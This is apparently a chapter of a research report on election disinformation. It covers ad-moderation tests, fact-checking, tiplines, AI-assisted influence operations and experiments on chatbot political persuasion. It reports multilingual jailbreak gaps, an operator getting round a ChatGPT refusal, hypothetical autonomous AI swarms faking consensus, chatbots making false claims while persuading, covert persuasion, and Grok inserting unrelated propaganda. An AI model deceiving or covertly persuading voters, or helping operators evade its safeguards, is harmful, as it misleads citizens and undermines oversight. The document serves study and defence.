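The campaign group Global Witness repeatedly tested ad moderation in 2022. In Brazil it submitted advertisements that gave the wrong voting date, discredited the election or urged people to stay at home. Facebook rejected one aimed at Indigenous voters, then approved it unchanged six days later. Fortune (2022) reports that the group placed its advertisements from Nairobi and London, with no "paid for by" notice and no Brazilian means of payment, and that Facebook's own safeguards should have caught each of these.

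| Where and when | Platform | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2022 (hate speech in English and Swahili) | Facebook | All |
| Brazil, August 2022 | Facebook | All |
| Brazil, September and October 2022 | Facebook | Half, both times |
| Brazil, October 2022 | YouTube | All |
| United States, October 2022 (20 adverts) | TikTok | 90 per cent |
| United States, October 2022 | YouTube | None |
| India, 2024 (48 adverts in English, Hindi and Telugu) | YouTube | All |
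| India, 2024 (22 adverts in several languages) | Facebook | 14 |
| Brazil, 2026 | Facebook | Eight adverts |

Global Witness found that YouTube approved every false advertisement in its Brazilian test. In the same month, YouTube rejected every one in the United States and suspended the channel that had submitted them, according to Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*. New York University's Cybersecurity for Democracy team, which worked on the American test, called this a "glaring contrast" in *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S*. YouTube evidently had the means to catch such material but was not applying them equally. TikTok approved almost everything in the United States, though, so the results don't show a simple division between America and other countries.

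Google, which owns YouTube, told Anchorage Daily News (2022) that it had reviewed the Brazilian advertisements and removed those that broke its rules. After the Indian test, by Global Witness and the digital rights group Access Now, Google pointed out that none of the advertisements had ever run and that it makes further checks after the first approval. When Global Witness repeated its American test in 2024, a TikTok spokesman told Fortune (2024) that four advertisements had passed the first stage of review by mistake but had not run. These replies have some force, because the testers cancelled the advertisements, so their tests show that the first check failed but not whether a later one would have worked.

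The samples are also small. YouTube rejected all 20 American advertisements, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. However, a system that usually works would not approve 48 out of 48 through bad luck alone.

Global Witness found that moderation in the United States had improved by 2024, particularly at Facebook. Progress is harder to see in Brazil. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes a test before this year's election in which Facebook approved eight advertisements containing disinformation, again submitted from London. Meta had not replied when Amnesty published. Platforms can also restrict too much, and EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) covers "technical incidents" that limited political accounts during the same campaign.

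### What a correction changes

In a typical experiment on corrections, participants see a false claim, a randomly chosen half then see a fact-check, and all of them report what they believe. *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports experiments of this kind in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and much of the effect remained more than two weeks later. The effect was large by the standards of persuasion research and was not confined to rich countries.

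Results from Brazil are less encouraging. *Fake News, Fact Checking, and Partisanship* (Pereira, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) tested corrections of rumours from the 2018 campaign and found that they did not reliably reduce belief. Those rumours were about candidates whom people already loved or hated, while many of the claims in the four-country study were about health or the economy, so corrections probably work least well on the claims that matter most in an election.

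People who see a correction are also less likely to share the claim. During the 2019 European election campaign, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party. Sharing was about 45 per cent lower among users who also saw a fact-check or were offered one. Each extra click required to share also reduced sharing substantially, which lends some support to WhatsApp's limits on forwarding.

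The effect is much smaller on a real platform. Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, studied AFP's French fact-checkers for 18 months. One of the researchers worked in the team and recorded 944 false or doubtful stories raised in its meetings. AFP checked some of these but not others, often for lack of time or firm evidence. The researchers compared how the two groups of stories spread before and after the checks came out, and found that a fact-check reduced circulation on Facebook by about 8 per cent. It also more than doubled the rate at which people deleted their posts, and those people shared less misinformation afterwards.

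The two French results are consistent if most sharing happens before the check appears or where people don't see it. A 45 per cent fall that applied to about 18 per cent of shares would produce an overall fall of 8 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because Facebook also demotes posts that fact-checkers rate false, but it suggests that speed and reach limit fact-checking more than people's stubbornness does. The 8 per cent figure is less certain than a randomised result, because stories that AFP could not check for lack of evidence may spread differently from the rest. It also comes from a wealthy country with one main language and the world's largest fact-checking organisation.

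Correcting voters' beliefs doesn't necessarily change how they vote. In *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) gave French voters accurate figures on immigration to correct misleading claims by the presidential candidate Marine Le Pen. The voters learned the facts but supported Le Pen as much as before.

### Teaching people to spot falsehoods

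Fact-checkers will never reach every rumour, so several teams have tried to make voters harder to fool. In *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment* (2020), Guess, Lerner and colleagues tested a short list of tips that Facebook had promoted in several countries. The tips improved the ability to tell true headlines from false by 17.5 per cent in a highly educated online sample of Indians, but had no measurable effect in a mostly rural part of northern India.

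*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested a longer lesson in a study of 1,224 people in the Indian state of Bihar before the 2019 general election. Trainers visited people at home and taught them for an hour. On average, the lesson did not significantly improve people's ability to identify false stories. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that favoured it.

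Sustained teaching has worked. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-month classroom course, also in Bihar, with about 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students who took it were better at telling true information from false, and still were four months later. The course dealt with health, but students also got better at judging political claims, and their parents improved too. The course needed classrooms, teachers and the help of a state agency, so a campaign can't organise one a month before the vote.

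In a Kenyan experiment, *Emotion- versus Reasoning-Based Drivers of Misinformation Sharing*, Athey, Cersosimo and colleagues (2023) sent several thousand people five-day courses by text message. A course on how posts manipulate emotions reduced people's willingness to share misinformation more than a course on checking a post's reasoning did. Participants had signed up and knew they were in a study, so the effect may be smaller among ordinary voters.

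Prebunking, or warning people about a rumour before they encounter it, is better suited to elections because some rumours are easy to predict. Allegations about Brazil's voting machines, for example, return every election. In *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility*, Carey and colleagues (2025) told Americans and Brazilians in advance how officials keep elections secure. This raised confidence in the vote and reduced belief in fraud. Statements from politicians who had reason to say the opposite also helped. An electoral court can publish explanations of election security without waiting for a rumour or deciding which posts to remove.

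### Tiplines and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit

WhatsApp has no public post to label, so fact-checkers rely on tiplines. When a user forwards a doubtful message to one, a bot compares it with earlier fact-checks. If one matches, the bot sends it immediately. Otherwise, a fact-checker decides whether to investigate and replies later.

*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) analysed 580 text claims in English, Hindi and Telugu that 451 people sent between March and May 2021 to the tiplines of six Indian organisations working together as the Ekta consortium. A new claim typically took a couple of days to check. In about two-thirds of cases, the fact-checkers judged the tip out of scope or could not find enough information to settle it. The study left out pictures, videos and other languages, so it covers only part of what the tiplines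 received, but these numbers are tiny for elections in four states and a territory.

Two days is also slow for WhatsApp. The miscaptioned video in Mandi spread within ten minutes. Much of what goes viral in India is old, and a tipline can help with a rumour that returns every year, but it is too slow to counter a new one on the eve of a vote.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a specialist tipline, opened in India in March 2024, less than a month before voting began. Its head, Raina, explains the procedure in *Year of elections*. Anyone can send the unit audio or video they suspect was made with AI. Staff review each file and run suspicious ones through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate AI, the unit asks outside forensic experts for an opinion, then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the file. It also shares its analysis with 12 fact-checking partners,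 who decide whether the content is misleading.

During the general election the unit reviewed hundreds of audio and video files. If each had come from a different person, the senders would have been fewer than one in 400,000 of India's WhatsApp users. The unit's work also reaches people who don't send it files, because partners publish the results. Its reports to ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, led the company to ban a series of users. The unit found fewer deepfakes than real or crudely edited videos with synthetic sound added. Sound is the harder problem because background music or noise can defeat the detection tools, and Indian parties have used cloned voices heavily.

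Tiplines are probably more useful for learning what is circulating than for correcting it. Shahi and Hale cite research showing that much of the content sent to tiplines arrives before it appears in large public groups, and that people often pass on corrections from someone close to them. That would let a few hundred tipline users reach many more people, but only if people are willing to contradict a relative or neighbour in front of the group and there are paid staff to answer the tips. Huang and Varnham O'Regan report in *Meta Cuts Funding for Fact-Checking on WhatsApp as Elections Loom* that Meta was already reducing payments for fact-checking on WhatsApp before India's 2024 election.

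### Language models' own safeguards

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, and do much of that training and testing in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared how two OpenAI models responded to harmful requests in different languages. The models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in those with plenty. The first group included Swahili and Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers.

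Those models are now long out of date, and later ones have closed much of the gap in factual knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's model answered about 91 per cent of translated exam questions correctly in Brazilian Portuguese, 90 per cent in Hindi and 88 per cent in Swahili. It scored only 81 per cent in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, so the problem remains in languages with less text. Exam questions are also an easy test, because the answers have been in books for years. A model's answer about yesterday's rumour in a Kenyan county depends on what it can find online.

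Fact-checkers supply some of the reliable pages that chatbots draw on, and far more of them in English. *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Brazilian organisation Lupa searched Google's index of fact-checks for cases involving AI and found 427 in English and 111 in Portuguese. If local fact-checkers close, chatbots will have fewer reliable pages to draw on in the languages where their answers are already weakest.

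Training ChatGPT to refuse more requests would have done little to stop Operation High Five, the Philippine campaign that used it to praise President Marcos. The operators asked for cheerful ten-word comments on the news, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse, whether in Taglish or English. OpenAI had to find and ban the accounts instead.

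## What language models change in running an operation

When OpenAI bans an influence operation's accounts, its investigators can read what the operators asked its models for. The company has published summaries of such cases since February 2024, and they are the most detailed public evidence of how influence operations use language models. By October 2025 it had reported more than 40 networks, including networks of fraudsters and hackers. OpenAI repeatedly found that they had added AI to their existing routines instead of designing new ones around it.

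### From the plan to the progress report

An organisation with its own staff and strategy can plan an operation without a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. A Chinese-origin network called Nine-emdash Line, which attacked President Marcos of the Philippines among others, used ChatGPT to look for niche forums and to ask how to start a TikTok challenge. OpenAI thought the network's research requests gave it more convenience than a search engine but not necessarily more capability.

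Language models save more work on long texts than on short ones. A ten-word comment takes little effort to write by hand, but a website that imitates a newspaper needs a steady supply of articles. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines one such site, DCWeekly, which belonged to a Russian-backed network that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The researchers studied nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators adopted AI, and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

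This suggests that the effort or expense of writing had limited the site's output, although its operators may have had other reasons to expand at the time. Doubling the output would not necessarily have doubled the number of readers.

Some operators write little of what they publish. In 2026 a Russian group used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The group wanted to look authoritative, and copied scholarship probably did that better than generated text.

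Translation helps most when the operators are foreign. Operation Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Some of its users wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and a hired operator in Pakistan wrote in English, but they posted on Facebook pages in Argentinian Spanish. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to traditional ones used to expose operators, and Daepp and colleagues report that AI helps them avoid these mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, still spotted suspicious accounts because they were arguing on a Taiwanese forum and in English in the United States at the same time.

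Operators may also publish translations that they cannot check. Stop News, a Russian operation aimed partly at Africa, published a video whose French caption had a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. Apparently nobody who knew French had checked the caption.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, argue that the shortage of text that makes models weak in many African languages also weakens the software that platforms and fact-checkers use to detect manipulation. An operation can hire a local speaker to make up for its model's weakness, but that doesn't improve the detection software.

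Indian influencers already valued varied wording, and language models now produce it with almost no effort. A user in Fish Food, an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, got seven tweets from one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one of them. This defeats a search for identical text, but not investigators' other checks on accounts. Operators also try to hide signs of AI writing. A user in No Bell, a Russian operation in Africa, asked for articles without long dashes. A Ghanaian website published one after somebody had deleted the dashes, which garbled the text.

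By generating replies, an operation can stage a whole argument. One Nine-emdash Line operator posted criticism of Hong Kong democracy activists, then generated a reply defending them for a second account to post. In another Chinese case, operators used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game and then an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

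The clearest sign that models can take over longer conversations comes from fraud. A romance scam run from Cambodia attracted Indonesian men with paid advertisements. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist talked to them first, and then people took over, using ChatGPT and other automation. The scammers' records suggest that they handled hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify this. Long private conversations would have taken a Philippine troll farm's staff months. A political operation organised like this scam could hold them with far fewer people, though it would still have to pay for the advertisements.

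Running fake accounts still takes people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres in which operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. But Trolling Stone's contractor had instructions to make 20 posts a day from each fake account and send daily updates, much as InfinitUs set targets for its team in Manila. One Chinese progress report claimed 300 operators in one province.

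Some operators use language models mainly for paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, covers Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Contractors already had reason to exaggerate their results, and a model makes that easier. Using one can also leave investigators with the operators' own description of their aims, which they seldom had before.

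### What the operations reached

OpenAI published its first report devoted to influence operations in May 2024, while India was still voting. It covered five operations, including one run by Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Stoic used AI to write articles and comments and to invent people, mostly to support Israel over the war in Gaza, but some of its activity targeted India's election. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* reports that none of the five gained significant traction with real people. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now investigates such cases for OpenAI, said operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". Some of the few genuine reactions came from users calling the posts fake.

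Some later operations got further. OpenAI rated them on Nimmo's scale.

| Operation | Main audience | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, 2025 | Africa and Britain | 172 followers on X; about 5,100 views per YouTube video | 2 |
| Nine-emdash Line, 2025 | Philippines, Vietnam, Hong Kong | Few or no reactions to most posts | 2 |
| Trolling Stone, 2025 | Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
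| No Bell, reported 2026 | Africa, including Kenya | One Facebook page with 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Fish Food, reported 2026 | Several continents | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers; no mainstream coverage | High 3 |
| Data centre and tariff campaigns, reported 2026 | United States | Little or no reaction | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Europe and United States | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
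| Dark Clark, 2026 | Latin America | False stories in news outlets, according to the operators | 5 |

The three highest scores went to operations that got material into existing news outlets. No Bell invented a scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 articles. Bot Mutiny reports that an Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. A model is useful for this because it can write the long, fluent copy that editors want, but the readers come from the news site. Such a placement also raises an operation's score on Nimmo's scale, even if hardly anyone reads the article.

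Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has placed in Category 5, the level for amplification by a celebrity or politician. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also recruited people in Latin America to do research for a front organisation, apparently without telling them who was behind it. Much of what the organisation published seems to have been the recruits' own work, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Dark Clark, the operation with the highest score, therefore seems to have relied less on AI for its content than most of the others.

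Fish Food provides a rough test of what makes a post spread. One prompt produced all six of its matching tweets. The most popular, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. The sample is tiny and includes no human-written tweets for comparison, but small differences in wording can hardly explain such a gap.

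The Chinese progress reports show similar results on a larger scale. One unit recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3 per cent, got over 300 shares or comments. The operators produced these figures themselves and had no obvious reason to understate them.

### What company reports miss

OpenAI's reports cover only what its investigators caught on its own products. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company has a record of what they ask it. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams had experimented with two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI might never have connected the user to the campaign against Takaichi if the user had not asked ChatGPT for help. Operators also combine products. Those behind Stop News used ChatGPT to write prompts that they apparently gave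 to another company's video generator.

Undetected operations may be more skilful than those in the reports, because careful operators have good reason to avoid a product whose owner monitors its use. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware wrote short political messages in the voices of invented people. Nobody has yet tested how well this would work in a real coordinated campaign.

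Most of the operations in OpenAI's reports are foreign, but most of those in the Philippines, India, Brazil and Kenya have been domestic. A local agency that writes about local politicians in its own language looks much like any other marketing customer, so it may be harder to notice. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said that generative AI had cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations (Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025)). If Eib is right, much of the growth may be among small firms that don't appear in any report.

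A ban from ChatGPT also leaves the operation's social media accounts in place. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found some of Nine-emdash Line's accounts on X, and they had kept posting after OpenAI banned the operators.

### Counting AI incidents in 2024

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, counted the uses of AI that the press reported in all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It found incidents in 80 per cent of them (IPIE, 2025). Its database contains 215 incidents, according to Hodges' Model's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025).

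Candidates and parties produced 25 per cent of the incidents and foreign actors 20 per cent, while 46 per cent had no known source. These figures are good evidence that AI use was widespread and that politicians used it themselves, but they provide almost no evidence about scale, because one fake picture and a wave of 50 million cloned-voice calls could each count as one incident.

The totals also depend on how hard people look. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon searched 1,536 news articles from the first half of 2024 and found 62 AI-related cases in India alone. That would be 29 per cent of the panel's world total, so the two teams probably defined an incident differently or searched to different depths. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative* points out that campaigns often have little incentive to reveal that they use AI. About 90 per cent of the panel's incidents involved creating content, but reporters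 can see that use, whereas internal uses such as translating a brief or writing a progress report rarely make the news.

The panel classed 69 per cent of incidents as harmful, based on how the coverage portrayed them. Harmless uses attract less coverage, so the true share of harmful uses is probably lower. The panel says the effect on any one election is still hard to measure.

### AI agents posing as citizens

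In the cases so far, people have run the operations and used AI as an assistant. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could also take over much of the work of running them. The group of 22 includes Maria Ressa, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of actions by themselves) with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a shared aim in different words, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little supervision.

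They warn of faked consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it. If agents joined many separate communities and each argued for the same view in the local style, members might conclude that people on all sides had reached it independently. Some would then repeat it, which would make the agreement partly real. Older bots could not do this well because they repeated themselves, and human trolls were too expensive to keep in hundreds of communities for years.

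Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as an example of the limits on human-run operations. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But this example also supports the sceptics. The agency had produced plenty of content and most of it reached the same few people, so more content might have reached them too.

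Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues write that by October 2026 there was no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They divide AI-enabled operations into four levels, and nearly all of OpenAI's cases fit the lower two.

| Level | What the AI does | Closest case in OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | Most cases |
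| 2. Coordinated personas | Helps people run invented characters with distinct identities | Chinese accounts posing as students, mothers and clerks in America |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | None |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate aims | None |

They expect mixed teams before fully automated ones, because local people bring established accounts, cultural knowledge and other people's trust.

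Sceptics can reply that a thousand agents still need a thousand accounts and an audience. Platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within days, by the operators' own count. Operation High Five's accounts lasted longer but had almost no followers. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more broadly that mass persuasion is difficult in any case.

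Those who fear swarms answer that patient agents could earn an audience by being pleasant to talk to. Stop News's AI newsreader had attracted only about 1,900 followers on each of two platforms, but it read out scripts and did not talk to anyone. Carney's experiment in Tamil Nadu gives more reason for concern, since most of the persuasion seemed to come from ordinary members' conversations in party WhatsApp groups. An agent that passed as an ordinary member could join in the same kind of conversation. Passing would be harder in Mandi, where volunteers add residents they can meet in person, than in a large group of strangers.

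In much of Africa, faked agreement online would at first reach only a minority. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that 36 per cent of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Radio is still the most widely used news source in the countries that Afrobarometer surveys. But those online include journalists, teachers and officials, who may mistake the faked agreement for public opinion. If a radio host repeats it on air, it reaches people whom fake accounts could not, and those listeners cannot check who started it.

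The shortage of audiences matters much less for harassment, because the target is the only reader the operators need. In one progress report, Chinese operators described using more than 50 fake accounts against a single pro-Taiwan user on X. In other reports, operators claimed that dissidents posted less or gave up after such treatment. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, and several of the targets were still posting in November 2025. Language-model agents that posted around the clock and never repeated an insult would make such campaigns cheaper to run and harder to filter out.

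## How persuasive language models are in experiments and in ordinary use

A Philippine troll farm could not afford a long private conversation with every voter, but a language model can hold one for about five cents. Researchers have therefore tried to measure what such conversations do to people's political views. Most of their experiments use paid participants and test overt persuasion, in which the conversation is openly meant to change someone's mind. Stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into ordinary use, is harder to study. The best test was not published until November 2026, and it found an effect about a tenth as large as that of overt persuasion.

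### Conversations about candidates

The best-known experiments on candidates are in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people chatted with an AI model randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia (2025), they exchanged three rounds of messages with it and knew it would try to persuade them. The model had instructions to stay polite and factual and to fit its arguments to what each person cared about.

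Participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale from one candidate to the other. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times what earlier experiments found for television and online adverts. Harris's share of voting intentions rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked to the pro-Harris model, and Trump's rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

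The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before the countries' 2025 national elections. In both countries, candidate preference differed by about 10 points between people who had talked to a model supporting one side and people who had talked to a model supporting the other. That gap combines shifts in opposite directions. Compared with what the same Canadians had said beforehand, Mark Carney's vote share rose by 5.0 points after a conversation in his favour, and Pierre Poilievre's rose by 7.2 points after a fact-based conversation in his favour. These shifts are still two to five times as large as the American ones.

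Opinions changed most on issues where they were least settled. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, among 193 people without strong views on it, those who heard the case for a "yes" vote were 23 points more favourable afterwards than those who heard the case against. Few people in the state had spent years arguing about psychedelics, whereas almost every American adult already had an opinion of Trump.

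The models persuaded mainly by presenting facts or claims that looked factual. When Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts and evidence, the 10-point gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, examined why some models persuade better than others. It had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could have stopped after two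 turns and still been paid.

The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. There was a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training.

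Training a model specifically to persuade also increased its effect. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An influence operation could do the same on its own computers.

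The model's instructions also mattered. Telling a model to load its argument with facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the simpler instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the campaigner mostly listens and exchanges personal stories.

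Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried giving the model a person's starting opinion and reasons, and training it on details such as age, party and ideology, but no method added more than one point. This conflicts with earlier work by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who found that messages tailored to personality were clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, suggest that part of the conflict comes from different definitions of personalisation.

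A chatbot also responds to what the other person types, so even the "non-personalised" conversations contained some tailoring. Personal data about the voter may add little to that. If so, the scarcity of voter data that limited Cambridge Analytica in Kenya would hardly limit a chatbot.

The more persuasive settings were also less accurate. Instructing the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. A chatbot combining all the most effective settings would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who began by disagreeing by 26.5. It would make about 22 checkable claims in a conversation, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for the average chatbot in the study.

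The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign that wants only to persuade may therefore spread misinformation without intending to. At the estimated rate, each voter would receive six or seven false claims in a private chat that fact-checkers don't see.

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. It made most of them slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

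### Compared with adverts and expert persuaders

These shifts matter to a campaign only if they are larger than it could get by other means, and in early 2025 they were not. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude models with videos, including real campaign adverts, in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In the first, both the chatbot and a three-minute video raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second, the chatbot was no more persuasive than adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

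Newer models have been more persuasive than the adverts. Later in 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The first four models moved support by an average of 20 points on immigration, against 13.5 for an advert, and by 13.6 points on the minimum wage, against an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because the advert failed to load, so the researchers adjusted a figure from the earlier study. Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok the least, but even Grok was more persuasive than the adverts.

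Human persuaders did no better than language models in typed conversations about British policies, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested several groups of people. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for time to prepare, and earned bonuses for persuading people.

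| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the AI's lead came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Matching them would still be a great improvement for a troll farm, which could never hire world-class debaters.

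Language models can also persuade people to take some kinds of action. In the same study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give their own money to Save the Children. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers told models to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim, and this also worked. These results show that the effect goes beyond survey answers, but not that it extends to voting, which takes much more effort than signing a petition on the same screen.

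Knowing who made a chatbot may do little to protect voters from being persuaded by it. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that they would debate either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Participants who expected the Chinese model trusted its intentions less before the conversation, but it changed their minds just as much. Both companies were invented, though, so participants had no record to dislike. A well-known Chinese product might be less persuasive among Filipinos, whose government is in a territorial dispute with China.

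Claiming to be human also made no difference to how persuasive Claude was in the first of the 2025 experiments comparing chatbots with videos. A false identity may still help an operation start a conversation that a voter would refuse to have with a machine.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all these studies the researchers arranged the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined how much a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. In May 2025, xAI's Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users could be far more discreet.

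The researchers built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups and paid them for eight weeks to have at least ten conversations a week.

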